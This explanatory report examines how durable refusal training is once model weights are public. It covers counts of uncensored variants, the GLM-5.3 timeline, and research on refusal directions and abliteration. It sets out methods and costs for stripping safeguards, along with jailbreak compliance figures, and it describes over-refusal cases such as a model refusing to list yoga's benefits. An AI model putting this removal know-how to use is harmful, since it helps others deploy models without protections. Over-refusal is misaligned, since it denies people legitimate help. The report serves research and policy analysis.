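# Open-weight model releases and uncensored variants: how durable safeguards are once the weights are public

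## Open weights, refusal training and uncensored variants

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model whose trained parameters, called weights, anyone can download, run and change. Developers usually train such a model to decline harmful requests before publishing it. Other people then publish copies that no longer decline, sometimes within days. These copies are called uncensored variants. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), a survey by the AI security company 10a Labs, counted 3,471 original uncensored variants that appeared on a single hosting platform between January 2024 and March 2026.

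Researchers disagree about why refusal training can be removed. The training methods may be weak, developers may put too little work into them, or perhaps no safeguard built into a model can last once its weights are public.

### From training to a downloadable file

A language model is a neural network, a program that passes data through layers of simple connected units. The weights are numbers that set the strength of each connection. During training, the network makes predictions, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce its errors. The weights produce all of the finished model's behavior, including its refusals.

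Most of the computing usually goes into pretraining, in which the developer runs billions or trillions of examples through the network. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 independent experts wrote for governments, this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Pretraining produces a base model with broad knowledge and skill. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that some of that knowledge is harmful. The base model has not been trained to withhold it.

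Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers first train it on example conversations. People then rate its answers, and developers adjust the weights towards the answers that score well, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Refusal training is part of this process. Some of the requests in the training material are harmful, and refusals to those requests get the good ratings. Many developers add adversarial training, in which they write prompts that trick the model into answering harmful requests and then train it to refuse those prompts as well.

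Anyone who downloads a model's weights gets the results of pretraining for free. To remove the refusals, they only have to undo part of post-training, which needs less computing power than pretraining.

A developer can keep a model private, offer it through an app, let other companies' software send requests to it through a programming interface (an API), or publish the weights online. People often call the last option "open source", but most developers who choose it keep their training data and code private, so "open-weight" is more accurate. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint work of the Chinese developer Z.AI and the safety organisation Concordia AI, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) observe that a developer can release a closed model's weights at any time but can never reverse the release.

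### Safeguards in the weights and around the model

*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) divides safeguards into those that restrict access to a model, those that train it to refuse, and those that control its inputs and outputs. Only the trained refusals are part of the weights. Input filters are separate programs that screen prompts before they reach the model, output filters check answers before they reach the user, and monitoring and account bans depend on the developer running the service.

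The filter is separate software from the model, so a downloader can leave it out. Casper and colleagues call such tools valuable to release alongside a model but trivial to disable, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* contains the same judgement. Tse and colleagues still see some use in them, since they prevent accidental misuse, deter unskilled abusers and give honest companies something to build on.

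According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a developer who hosts a model can monitor usage, limit the rate of requests, revoke access, investigate abuse, update the safeguards and discontinue the model, but can do none of this with a copy that someone else has downloaded.

| Safeguard | Model on the developer's servers | Downloaded copy |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Users can sometimes get round it with a prompt; the developer can retrain the model and replace it for everyone | Works until someone changes the weights; a corrected version reaches only those who choose to install it |
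| Input and output filters | Users cannot switch them off; the developer can patch them at any time | Work only if the downloader chooses to run them |
| Monitoring | The developer can see patterns of abuse and investigate | The developer sees nothing |
| Rate limits and account bans | The developer can slow or cut off a user | No account exists to ban |
| Withdrawal of the model | The developer can switch it off for everyone | Platforms can take the files down, but existing copies keep working |

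A developer that hosts its own models can withdraw them, patch the safeguards around them and put them back, as Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, did in June and July 2026. On 12 June the US government ordered it to suspend foreign nationals' access to two closed models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it understood the reason to be a reported way of getting round Fable 5's safeguards. It thought the order disproportionate but complied by disabling both models for all its customers. *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Stan, 2026) reports that this was three days after launch. Fable 5 was available again worldwide on 1 July, according to *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back, and that's no fairy tale* (Schenck, 2026). *Anthropic Redeploys Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5*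 (Kanchwala) describes a new classifier (a filter that sorts requests) meant to block attempts at exploitation.

Casper and colleagues compare a closed and an open-weight model from the same company. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside testers found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. If testers had found the same fault in gpt-oss-120b, the open-weight model OpenAI released that August, OpenAI could not have undone the release. People were downloading the model over 3 million times a month, and OpenAI had no way to change or recall their copies.

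A developer's ability to enforce safeguards depends on who controls the machine on which the model runs. A company that hosts an open-weight model can apply every filter that a closed model has. The Chinese developer Moonshot AI served its Kimi K3 from its own systems from 16 July 2026 and published the weights on 27 July. For those eleven days it could filter all use of the model, but afterwards it could do so only for customers who stayed on its systems. Some developers let customers fine-tune closed models through an API. Tse and colleagues note that this can also override refusals, though the developer can still monitor the process and stop it.

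Tse and colleagues conclude that, with the outer layers gone, safety training is the only mitigation that still applies after release. In its July 2026 evaluation, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes refusal training as a technique that people with access to the weights can often easily reverse.

### Jailbreaks and changes to the weights

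A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to answer something it would normally refuse, without changing the model's weights. The next user who asks the same question plainly still gets a refusal, and a host who learns of the jailbreak can train the model to resist it or filter it out. Jailbreaks work on both closed and open-weight models, and Anthropic suspects that perfect resistance to them is not currently possible.

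Rewording a harmful request can make models much more likely to answer it. *Guardrails Under Test*, a 2026 commentary from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, describes a pilot in which Tech Against Terrorism put terrorism-related requests to 27 models. The testers measured the compliance rate, the share of harmful test requests that a model answers instead of refusing. The rate rose from 17 to 42 percent when they changed only the stated reason for a request, from an openly harmful purpose to research.

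Tampering is a change to the released model itself, in its weights or its internal activity. A change saved in the weights persists, so it affects every later prompt, users need no trick, and every downloaded copy of the altered model includes it. The same pilot included two models whose safety training someone had deliberately removed. One complied with 89 percent of requests and the other with 100 percent. The contrast with a reworded prompt is clear, but two models are too few to describe a typical uncensored variant.

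People who make and spread these variants use four main kinds of change:

- Fine-tuning is further training on new data, and it can wear refusals away even when the person doing it has no such aim.
- Abliteration is a direct edit to the weights that suppresses refusal without retraining the model, which is possible because refusal has a fairly compact representation inside it.
- Merging blends the weights of two or more models, for instance to give an uncensored variant stronger reasoning.
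- Quantisation is compression: it stores each weight with less precision so that the model fits on ordinary computers.

10a Labs found that producers remove the refusals and redistributors, mostly different people, compress and repackage the results. Quantisation is on the list because of this division of labour, although it is not itself intended to remove refusals.

According to *Guardrails Under Test*, removing safeguards through abliteration can also make models perform measurably worse than the originals, though the outcome is uncertain at the largest scale. This is why durability in this field usually means how much effort it takes to undo a safeguard while keeping the model useful, so a safeguard that can't be removed without ruining the model would count as durable.

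### What "uncensored" covers

10a Labs uses "uncensoring" for techniques that intentionally remove safety guardrails from a model's weights. Everyday usage is looser and does not distinguish between three kinds of refusal.

A safety refusal declines a request because the answer could help someone do serious harm, such as building a weapon. Over-refusal is the error of declining a harmless request that resembles a harmful one, such as a nurse's question about which dose of a drug is dangerous. Anthropic acknowledged in its June statement that many users found Fable 5's safeguards overly broad. In political censorship, the model avoids a subject because a government or a company does not want it discussed, whether or not the answer would be dangerous. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions refusal as one of several ways developers can keep a system out of controversy. People who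 disagree about a controversial subject will also disagree about whether the model should refuse to discuss it.

A variant's label does not show which of these its maker or users objected to. Somebody may download one for help with an attack, or because the original model would not discuss a murder scene in a novel. A method that suppresses refusals in general is likely to suppress all three kinds, but it would have less effect on censorship that takes the form of slanted answers, since those are not refusals. Figures for "uncensored" models are therefore an imperfect guide to the demand for removing safety refusals, the safeguard whose durability is in question here.

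### Three explanations and what each predicts

The first possible explanation is that the techniques are weak. Refusal training would then change a model's behaviour but leave its abilities intact. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes an earlier paper by Jain and colleagues in which fine-tuning typically adds only a minimal "wrapper" over what the model can already do. *Guardrails Under Test* also describes guardrails as a thin layer, and proposes building refusal so deeply into a model that removing it would destroy the capability that made the model worth taking. If this explanation is right, an attempt that strips refusal from an ordinary model should leave a more deeply trained one either still refusing or useless. It would be evidence against the explanation if more deeply trained models lost their refusals just as quickly and remained useful.

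*Beyond the Binary* (2026) calls on developers to go beyond broad commitments to openness and invest in safeguards designed for open release. *Guardrails Under Test* likens current spending on such research to a rounding error compared with spending on capability. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, developers' approaches vary widely, so it is possible to test whether more effort helps. If it does, the developers who do more should see their safeguards removed less often.

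Raw counts of variants will not settle that, however. 10a Labs concluded that producers work on Alibaba's Qwen models mainly because so many people use them, and a careful developer with a popular model may well collect more uncensored variants than a careless developer with an unpopular one. A fair comparison would use models of similar popularity and include how hard it was to remove the safeguards and how well the resulting variants work. Existing methods would be enough if the problem is that developers don't use them properly, but not if the problem is the methods themselves.

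Casper and colleagues hold the third view, that the limit is general. They write that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so resistant training can at most make harmful fine-tuning sufficiently onerous. A developer trains safeguards into the weights, but anyone who downloads the weights can train them further, and the developer can't intervene after that. If they are right, more effort and better methods from developers should change only how much work it takes to remove the safeguards.

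The claim is very hard to refute when stated so broadly, because any safeguard that holds today might fall to a larger budget tomorrow. It is more useful to ask how much effort, money and skill removal takes. Tse and colleagues describe a family of methods meant to push the effort of removal towards that of full retraining, where today a few steps of fine-tuning are often enough. If one of these methods succeeded, safeguards would still be removable in principle, but this would hardly matter, since anyone with that much money and skill could train their own model. Raising the work from an afternoon to a week would matter far less, because only one person has to do it. Tse and colleagues point out that a professional team can strip a model's safeguards and release the result for ordinary users to download. Removal therefore has to be hard enough to deter the best-equipped person who is willing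 to publish the result.

Pretraining data filtering, which leaves hazardous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it, is the hardest case for all three views. Tse and colleagues write that a downstream user cannot reactivate a capability the model never learned. That is true, but the user may be able to teach the model the capability or supply the missing information in a prompt. If the general-limit view is right, filtering should make the capability much harder to obtain but not prevent users from obtaining it.

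The effort needed to remove a safeguard is difficult to measure. Tse and colleagues cite work showing that the usual tests can make a safeguard look more durable than it is, so a model that withstands its developer's attacks may still fail quickly against one the developer did not think of.

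## How many uncensored variants exist and how fast they appear

Laboratory tests are an uncertain guide to how hard a safeguard is to remove, but the number of uncensored variants and how soon they appear after a release give a rough indication. Published counts range from about 3,500 to more than 12,000, depending largely on what is counted. One company launched a commercial variant of a leading Chinese model three days after the weights came out. If removal took a specialist team several months, uncensored variants would be rare and would arrive late.

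### How 10a Labs made its count

10a Labs published its survey in September 2026. Its researchers searched Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets, each in its own online folder, called a repository. They used 43 search terms that strongly suggest an uncensored model and 12 that suggest one only in context, including terms in Chinese and Japanese. They also went through everything that 15 known, prolific producers had published. They found 17,727 candidate repositories, published between January 2024 and early March 2026.

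OpenAI's GPT-5 then sorted the candidates and rejected 5,367 of them (30 percent) as false positives, leaving 12,360.

| What the repository holds | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Original uncensored model, whose producer removed the safeguards | 3,471 | 28% |
| Compressed redistribution of an existing uncensored model | 8,164 | 66% |
| Merge of an uncensored model with others | 547 | 4% |
| Dataset that 10a Labs class as malicious | 178 | 1% |

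The sorting is the weakest part of the study. GPT-5 labelled the repositories in a single pass, and no person checked its labels. 10a Labs did not measure how many models were wrongly labelled uncensored or how many uncensored models were wrongly excluded, so the figure of 3,471 has no margin of error. The researchers also did not test the models in the repositories, so the count may include models that are advertised as uncensored but were modified badly.

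Still, only a very large error would change the conclusion. Even if GPT-5 had mislabelled one original in ten, more than 3,100 would remain. The gaps in coverage probably matter more, and they make the count too low. 10a Labs did not search the Chinese platforms ModelScope and Gitee, private repositories, or files that people pass on directly, and a keyword search will miss a producer who doesn't advertise. Counting by repository has the opposite effect, because the same weights uploaded to two repositories count twice.

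### Producers, redistributors and their copies

At least 1,055 producers made the 3,471 originals. Sixty-one percent of them published only one uncensored model, while 22 producers made 31 percent of the originals, or about 49 each.

10a Labs found at least 1,011 redistributors, who compress these models and convert them to the formats that popular programs read. Only 24 percent of producers also redistribute. The researchers saw no sign that the two groups coordinate. Redistributors take what producers have posted publicly, and some convert models on request. The largest runs a partly automated conversion system with a public request page, where users have opened about 3,000 discussions.

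The 8,164 copies and 3,471 originals work out to 2.35 copies per original, which 10a Labs rounds to 2.4. But some originals are copied far more than others. Other people have repackaged one producer's 192 originals about 1,800 times, or more than nine times each on average. Without that producer, the ratio falls to about 1.9, and many obscure variants probably have no copies.

Redistribution is far more concentrated than production. The three largest redistributors published 4,205 of the 8,164 copies, or 52 percent (2,905, 936 and 364 respectively). The second largest selects models whose descriptions contain words associated with uncensoring, while the third has converted more than 26,000 models of every kind, of which the uncensored ones are a small part.

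10a Labs argue that uncensored models stay available because of these copies. Once other accounts hold a variant in several formats, taking down the producer's own page makes little difference. In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, a study of uncensored models and cybercrime, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) found that 33 percent of the uncensored models they had identified on Hugging Face had also spread to five other leading platforms.

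It is less clear how much depends on the three big redistributors. 10a Labs attributes their share to capacity, since they have automated systems, request pages and, in one case, a team. That explains who does the work today, but others might take over if those three stopped, because compressing a model requires much less skill than building one.

### The jump in output after November 2025

Until late 2025, making an uncensored variant required an understanding of a language model's internal workings and some coding. In November 2025 a free tool appeared that automates the removal of safeguards. WYSU's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), a story by the American broadcaster NPR, reports that the process can take as little as a few minutes. Noam Schwartz, who heads the AI security company Alice, told NPR that this was once a job for a senior data scientist at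 a leading laboratory, and that now anyone with an internet connection and a $400 laptop can do it.

10a Labs found no originals made with the tool in October 2025 and 132 in November, 55.5 percent of that month's output. Producers published about 89 originals a month in the 22 months before the tool appeared and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after, nearly four times as many. About 44 percent of all the originals came from those last months, which make up a sixth of the period 10a Labs studied.

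The tool accounts for only part of the increase. Its November share implies a total of about 238 originals that month, so producers made roughly 106 without it, which is more than the old monthly average. In early 2026 the tool accounted for 54 percent of new originals, or about 183 of the 338 made each month, leaving about 155 made by other means. On these figures, the tool supplied around three-quarters of the extra output, and output from older methods also grew. The tool's real share may be higher, because 21 percent of originals carry no sign of how the producer made them and a further 17 percent show abliteration but no particular tool.

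The fourfold jump may be overstated, for two reasons. First, 89 is an average over almost two years, and output was probably rising during that time. Lin and colleagues, who count much more broadly, found 42 new uncensored models in April 2023 and 872 in March 2025. A comparison with the autumn of 2025 alone would probably show a smaller jump. Second, 10a Labs could only find repositories that were still online when it searched. Older variants have had more time to disappear, so the early months look emptier than they were.

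The number of producers also grew, from roughly 640 to more than 1,055, and some of the newcomers used the tool more than once. The tool's users made 4.6 models each on average, compared with 2.1 for people who fine-tuned models on data with the refusals removed. Just under half of the tool's users made only one model, compared with 69 to 75 percent of people who used fine-tuning methods.

One producer used the tool on 72 different model families in 79 days. This suggests that refusal training leaves much the same weakness in models from many developers. If safeguards failed mainly because some developers were careless, a single automated method should have trouble with the more careful developers' models. The evidence is not conclusive, because a published variant may still refuse many requests or may have lost some of its ability.

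### Which models producers start from

Developers in the United States and Europe made most of the models that people have modified. 10a Labs group these developers as Western.

| Origin of the source model | Share of uncensored repositories | Main families within the group |
|---|---|---|
| Western | 57% | Meta's Llama (52%), Google's Gemma (17%), Mistral AI's models (15%) |
| Chinese | 38% | Alibaba's Qwen (80%) |
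| Other countries, such as the United Arab Emirates and South Korea | 1% | |
| Unknown | 4% | |

Two companies' models, Llama and Qwen, each account for about 30 percent of all the repositories (52 percent of 57 percent for Llama and 80 percent of 38 percent for Qwen). These figures are approximate because the shares within each group leave out models whose exact source 10a Labs could not identify.

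The share of new repositories based on Chinese models rose from 1 percent in the first quarter of 2024 to 55 percent in the second quarter of 2025, and has since moved between 43 and 51 percent. 10a Labs attributes the change to Qwen's popularity, and the habits of individual producers support that view. The most prolific producer of Chinese-based variants takes 61 percent of its source models from Chinese families, but two other prolific producers take 83 and 69 percent of theirs from Western ones. If producers had generally come to prefer Chinese models, those two would use more of them.

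Most of the activity involves small models. Those with 3 to 8 billion parameters make up 41 percent of all entries, and they run on a laptop or a home computer with a good graphics card. A repository count treats such a model the same as a variant of a model that needs a data centre and can find flaws in a web browser. The growth in numbers is therefore much better evidence of how easy it has become to remove safeguards than of how much dangerous ability is in circulation.

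### From variants to applications

10a Labs searched GitHub, the main public site for sharing code, to see what people build with these models. Out of 44,705 candidates, it identified 1,643 applications that run on an uncensored model, use one by default or recommend one. General chatbots make up 37 percent of these. Cybersecurity tools and document-processing programs account for 16 percent each, and the rest includes erotic role-play, storytelling and coding tools.

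10a Labs classed 411 of the applications (25 percent) as explicitly malicious, meaning that they were designed for hacking, fraud or writing malware, or that their content specifically exploited the lack of safeguards. It classed the other 1,232 (75 percent) as ambiguous, meaning that they could serve both legitimate and harmful ends.

Those two groups account for all 1,643 applications, so the scheme has no category for harmless ones. A program that summarises documents with an uncensored model counts as ambiguous, so the 75 percent is not a measure of how many applications are suspicious. The 25 percent includes both fraud tools and material that many people would consider merely distasteful. The count of programs dedicated to generating malware is more reliable and much smaller, at 9.

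Most of the applications have attracted little attention. GitHub users can mark a project with a star, and the 1,643 projects have about 11,600 stars in total, an average of about seven each. Popularity is uneven here as well, as the 109 applications built on one producer's models have 4,264 of those stars, more than a third.

The number of new applications rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month in late 2025. The rise accelerated in mid-2025, several months before the automated removal tool existed, so the rapid increase in new variants cannot have started it. 10a Labs links the rise to Ollama, a program and online registry that lets people easily download a model and run it on their own machine. The instructions for 43 percent of the applications mention Ollama, while 14 percent mention direct downloads from Hugging Face. A single family of variants is used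 in 499 of the applications, or 30 percent, mainly because Ollama's registry carries it by default.

This fits the idea that developers use whatever is easiest to run and ignore most of what is available. But the argument depends on timing, and open-weight models also became much more capable during 2025, which would have attracted application builders anyway.

Businesses use the same supply chain as hobbyists. One commercial AI service commissioned an uncensored variant of a Mistral model from a well-known producer and sells access to uncensored models through its API. Redistributors then made 73 repackaged copies of the variant, and 77 GitHub projects use either the variant or the company's API. Another 110 applications mention the messaging service Telegram, where users can talk to an uncensored model without installing anything.

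GitHub shows only applications whose developers share their code. Lin and colleagues also examined 188 web-based AI applications from seven online directories and found that 52 ran on uncensored models.

### Why other researchers get different totals

Lin and colleagues counted 11,598 uncensored models as of July 2025, more than three times as many as the originals that 10a Labs found eight months later. The counts differ mostly because the two groups defined what they were counting differently.

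10a Labs defines an original as a model from which somebody deliberately removed safeguards. Lin and colleagues include any model that can produce harmful content because it lacks proper safeguards, whether or not it ever had them. Their count therefore includes base models and models from before refusal training was common, with the earliest entries dating from March 2022. They also count compressed copies and merges together with originals. The nearest equivalent in the 10a Labs data is the total excluding datasets, which is 12,182 models.

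Their method also finds models that a keyword search would miss. Lin and colleagues began with 17,104 models on Hugging Face and mapped which were built from others, which shared training data, and which were compressed copies. They labelled 1,218 models as uncensored and 1,218 as censored from their descriptions, then trained a neural network to label the rest using each model's own description and those of its relatives. The network can identify an uncensored model even when its page is uninformative, if the model descends from an uncensored one and its maker trained it on toxic text.

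On models with known labels, the network was right 98.9 percent of the time, compared with 74 percent for a simple search for telltale words. The known labels came from the models' own descriptions, so this test mostly shows that the network can reproduce what makers say about their models. Lin and colleagues therefore also gave 55 harmful prompts to each of 106 models. The 84 labeled uncensored answered 69 percent of the prompts on average, and the 22 labeled censored answered 23 percent. The researchers took this as confirmation that all 84 were uncensored. The difference is large, but the label fits the group only loosely, since on average its models still refused almost a third of the harmful prompts.

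WYSU reports that Hugging Face listed over 6,000 abliterated models in May 2026, up from about 600 in 2024. Abliteration is only one method of removal, so the count leaves out models whose makers used only fine-tuning. It is still higher than the 10a Labs figure for originals made by every method, most likely because compressed copies usually keep the label of the model they came from. The count depends on how uploaders label their models. It is also cumulative, so it will keep rising even if producers slow down, as long as few old models disappear.

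Sokhansanj's 2025 study *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, which 10a Labs cites, covers 8,608 uncensored models. The most active 5 percent of producers made 60 percent of them.

| Count | What it includes | Period or date |
|---|---|---|
| 10a Labs: 3,471 | Models from which someone deliberately removed safeguards, without copies | January 2024 to March 2026 |
| WYSU: over 6,000 | Models listed as abliterated, apparently with copies | May 2026 |
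| Sokhansanj: 8,608 | Uncensored models on Hugging Face | 2025 |
| Lin and colleagues: 11,598 | All models without proper safeguards, including copies, merges and models that never had any | March 2022 to July 2025 |
| 10a Labs: 12,360 | Originals, copies, merges and datasets | January 2024 to March 2026 |

The count of 3,471 originals is the best measure of how often people strip safeguards, while the larger totals better reflect how easily a user can find a model that won't refuse. The difference between 3,471 and 11,598 isn't evidence of growth or of an error in one of the studies.

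### What download figures can show

Download counts depend even more on the definition used. Lin and colleagues report an average of 15,461 downloads across their 11,598 models, which implies a total of about 179 million. Twenty-five models had more than a million downloads each, and the most downloaded, Mistral-7B-v0.1, had nearly 20 million.

Mistral-7B-v0.1 is an original base model that the French company Mistral AI published without moderation mechanisms. Seven of the ten most downloaded models on the list are original releases by Mistral AI or the research group EleutherAI, and these seven account for about 73 million downloads, or 40 percent of the total. Many people who downloaded them presumably wanted a good free model to build on and did not care whether it would refuse requests. Without those seven models, the average falls to about 9,200 downloads per model. That is still well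 above what most of the models get, since only 8 percent of those in the study passed 10,000 downloads.

The headline figure is therefore a poor measure of demand for models without refusals. A better measure would count only downloads of variants whose producers removed safeguards, and would include every compressed copy of those variants, because most people with ordinary computers will run the compressed copies.

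Even a careful download total would not give the number of users, because it counts requests for files. A company's automated software tests may fetch the same model hundreds of times, and one enthusiast may download twenty variants and keep none of them. A single download can also serve many people. Lin and colleagues mention one online service with a reported 14,000 active users, whom the download figures would not count individually. The total does not include copies shared on other platforms or by memory stick.

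Download figures are useful for comparing the popularity of variants on the same platform and for tracking changes over time. They don't show how people use a model after downloading it, since nobody monitors copies on users' own computers. Estimating how many people use uncensored variants, and what share of them mean harm, requires other evidence.

### How quickly variants followed GLM-5.3

The release of GLM-5.3, a large model from Z.ai with strong hacking abilities, allows a fairly exact timeline.

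- **14 August 2026.** Z.ai presented the model but held back the weights, saying that it wanted to strengthen the safeguards first. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company acknowledged that it would not be able to control how people modified the model once the weights were public.
- **28 August.** Z.ai put the weights on Hugging Face, as the German site KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026) reported the next day.
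- **31 August.** An American start-up launched a commercial version with many of the safeguards removed, according to Wright (2026), in *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model*.
- **Within days of the release.** Modified copies were online, writes Vonk (2026), in *Open weights, no brakes*, a summary of research by Anthropic.
- **29 September.** Anthropic published that research. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, reported that they could get past the model's safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of simulated tests, depending on the technique.
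- **23 October.** Wright reported in a second article that the start-up had launched a cheaper version, eight weeks after Z.ai published the weights.

Vonk gives no date for the first modified copy, but it appeared within three days of the release. Z.ai released the weights on a Friday, and the start-up was selling its modified version the following Monday.

The low cost of the work makes such a short delay plausible. According to Vonk, Anthropic's researchers removed the refusals themselves with about 2,200 hours on a single graphics processor, at a cost of roughly $4,400. They estimated that an experienced team would need about 600 hours, or $1,200. Eight or nine processors working in parallel could finish that in three days. Anyone who wanted to be first also had two weeks' notice that the weights were coming.

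Those two weeks are a weak test of whether more effort by a developer helps. Z.ai spent the extra time on its safeguards, which delayed uncensored variants by a few days at most. But Fasano and colleagues judged that the model was released without meaningful safeguards, so the short delay doesn't show what a serious effort would achieve.

SUN MEDIA (2026), a Taiwanese news service, reports that the start-up's product was made for work that mainstream models often decline, such as offensive security testing, but that it will not produce sexual material involving children or text about self-harm.

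GLM-5.3 also reached its users differently from most uncensored models, through a company that rents out access. KIberblick puts the minimum hardware requirement at 217 gigabytes, far beyond a normal laptop, and Vonk notes that the full model needs data-centre equipment. Ordinary people can run a small variant once a redistributor has compressed it, but compression isn't enough for a model this size. Counts of repositories and downloads miss almost all rented use, since all the customers may depend on one copy of the weights.

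It is unclear how typical the three-day delay is. 10a Labs know when each variant appeared, but they report output by month and by quarter, not by days since the original model's release. GLM-5.3 was probably an unusually attractive target because it was famous before anyone could download it and a company stood to make money from a version that did not refuse. The first variant of an obscure model could appear months after release, or never, because nobody cares to make it. Delays, like raw counts, are therefore comparable only between models of similar popularity.

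## Why refusal training does not survive changes to the weights

People can uncensor a new model within days because refusal training changes little of the model. It teaches the model to decline requests but does not erase what the model learned in pretraining, so that knowledge remains when the refusals are removed.

### What safety training changes

*What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* (Jain, Lubana and colleagues, 2024) studied this habit in small models trained on an artificial language. Each input combined an operation with an object, and whether it was safe depended on the combination, just as "design a bicycle" is safe but "design a bomb" is not. After the models had learned to carry out the operations, the researchers used one of three kinds of safety training to teach each model to answer unsafe inputs with a fixed blank symbol.

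All three kinds made only small changes to the weights. The changes pushed unsafe inputs towards the null space of certain layers (the set of inputs that a layer turns into zero), so that little of an unsafe input reached the rest of the network. Safe and unsafe inputs formed two separate clusters in the models' internal activity, and Jain and colleagues found similar clusters in the real models Llama-2 7B and Llama-3 8B. But a blank symbol is much easier to learn than a refusal in conversation, so the details may not carry over to refusals in conversation.

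*How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024) reviews several papers that support the same conclusion. In one, Wei and colleagues showed that removing a carefully chosen 3 percent of a model's parameters can undo its safety training. This is good evidence that the model kept the knowledge through safety training, because deleting parameters cannot restore lost facts.

### Refusal as a direction

A model represents text as long lists of numbers, which change from layer to layer as it computes the next word. Researchers picture each list as a point in space. If the lists had only two numbers, each request would be a point on a map. Suppose the requests a model refuses lie further north than the ones it answers. North would then be the refusal direction, and an observer could use a request's latitude to predict whether the model would refuse it. A real model's space has thousands of dimensions, but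 a direction means the same thing there.

In 2024, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues reported in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* that refusal in each of 13 chat models, ranging from 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, depended on a single direction in the model's internal activations. When they erased this direction, the models largely stopped refusing harmful requests. Strengthening it made them refuse harmless requests too, and one model declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying yoga could be dangerous.

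Abliteration makes the same erasure permanent by editing the weights. Arditi and colleagues put the computing cost at less than $5 for a model with 70 billion parameters. The 13 models they studied came from four developers and covered two broad styles of safety training, so the weakness was not limited to one company. But all 13 had ordinary refusal training, so the result does not show how models with other kinds of safeguards would behave.

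Arditi and colleagues called their finding an existence proof and left open what the direction represents. It might represent harm or danger, and refusal might follow from that. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* and found a harmfulness direction distinct from the refusal direction.

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* distinguishes the harmfulness direction from the refusal direction by adding a question to each request, asking whether the request could cause harm. Pushing a harmless request along the harmfulness direction changed the model's answer from "No" to "Certainly". Pushing it along the refusal direction generally left the answer at "No", although the same push makes a model decline an ordinary request. In an online discussion of the paper, a reader objected that answering "No" to a question is not the same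 as declining to answer it. The researchers agreed that the refusal direction may only make the model produce the words that usually go with a refusal.

Zhao and colleagues also found that fine-tuning a model to accept harmful instructions barely changed its internal representation of harm. An uncensored variant may therefore still distinguish a dangerous request from a safe one, but the distinction no longer affects the reply. Two later papers support this. *HARC* (2026) found that harmfulness and refusal are separable in both the prompt and the response, and *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that the internal signs of harm grow clearer as a harmful reply gets longer.

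### Is there only one direction?

Several researchers have since disputed the one-direction account. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) used a different search method on models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families. They found several independent refusal directions, meaning that interfering with one leaves the others unaffected. They also found cones, which are regions where every direction controls refusal. On the map, a cone would be a range of headings, such as those from north to north-east.

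*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 sets of requests that models decline for different reasons. Some requests were hateful or criminal, some were too vague to answer, and some asked for things a language model cannot do. Each set had its own direction, and the cosine similarity between two directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means they are the same and 0 means they are at right angles.

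Yet when Joad and colleagues strengthened any one of the 11 directions, the result was nearly the same. The model refused more harmful requests, but also more harmless ones. The choice of direction mostly affected how the model worded its refusals.

Erasing the safety direction had a less uniform effect. Safety refusals and over-refusals collapsed, but the models still declined roughly 30 to 50 percent of requests that were vague or beyond their abilities. Since over-refusals disappear along with safety refusals, it is hard to tell from a variant's label why people want it.

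The refusal direction can also differ between languages. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) compared English with four other languages. The Belarusian refusal direction closely matched the English one, but the directions for Bashkir, Tajik and Yoruba diverged a good deal. An earlier study by Wang and colleagues had found roughly parallel directions in every language it tested. Part of the divergence depends on which layer researchers examine. In Bashkir the refusal signal peaks in later layers than in English, and at the layer used for English the two directions are almost at right angles.

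A single direction is too simple a description of how models represent refusal, but it works much better as an explanation of why refusals are easy to remove, because a model can have many refusal directions and still lose most of its safety refusals to one edit. Young (2026), in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, compared five pairs of older and newer releases and found that removing refusals had not become uniformly harder.

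### The first few words

Zhao and colleagues suspect that refusal is largely a matter of producing certain words, which fits an earlier finding that safety training acts mainly on the first few tokens of a reply. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave two chat models 330 harmful instructions. Llama-2-7B-Chat began its reply with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1 percent of cases, and Gemma 7B began with "I am unable" in 96.7 percent.

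The researchers then made the base versions of both models, which had no safety training, start every reply with a short refusal. For Llama, the share of harmful replies fell from 68.6 percent to between 2.1 and 16.4 percent, depending on the wording of the refusal. For Gemma, it fell from 85.4 percent to between 1.0 and 14.1 percent. People who write "I cannot" rarely go on to do what they declined, and a base model learns this pattern from ordinary text. Safety training can therefore make a model look safe by changing only how its replies begin.

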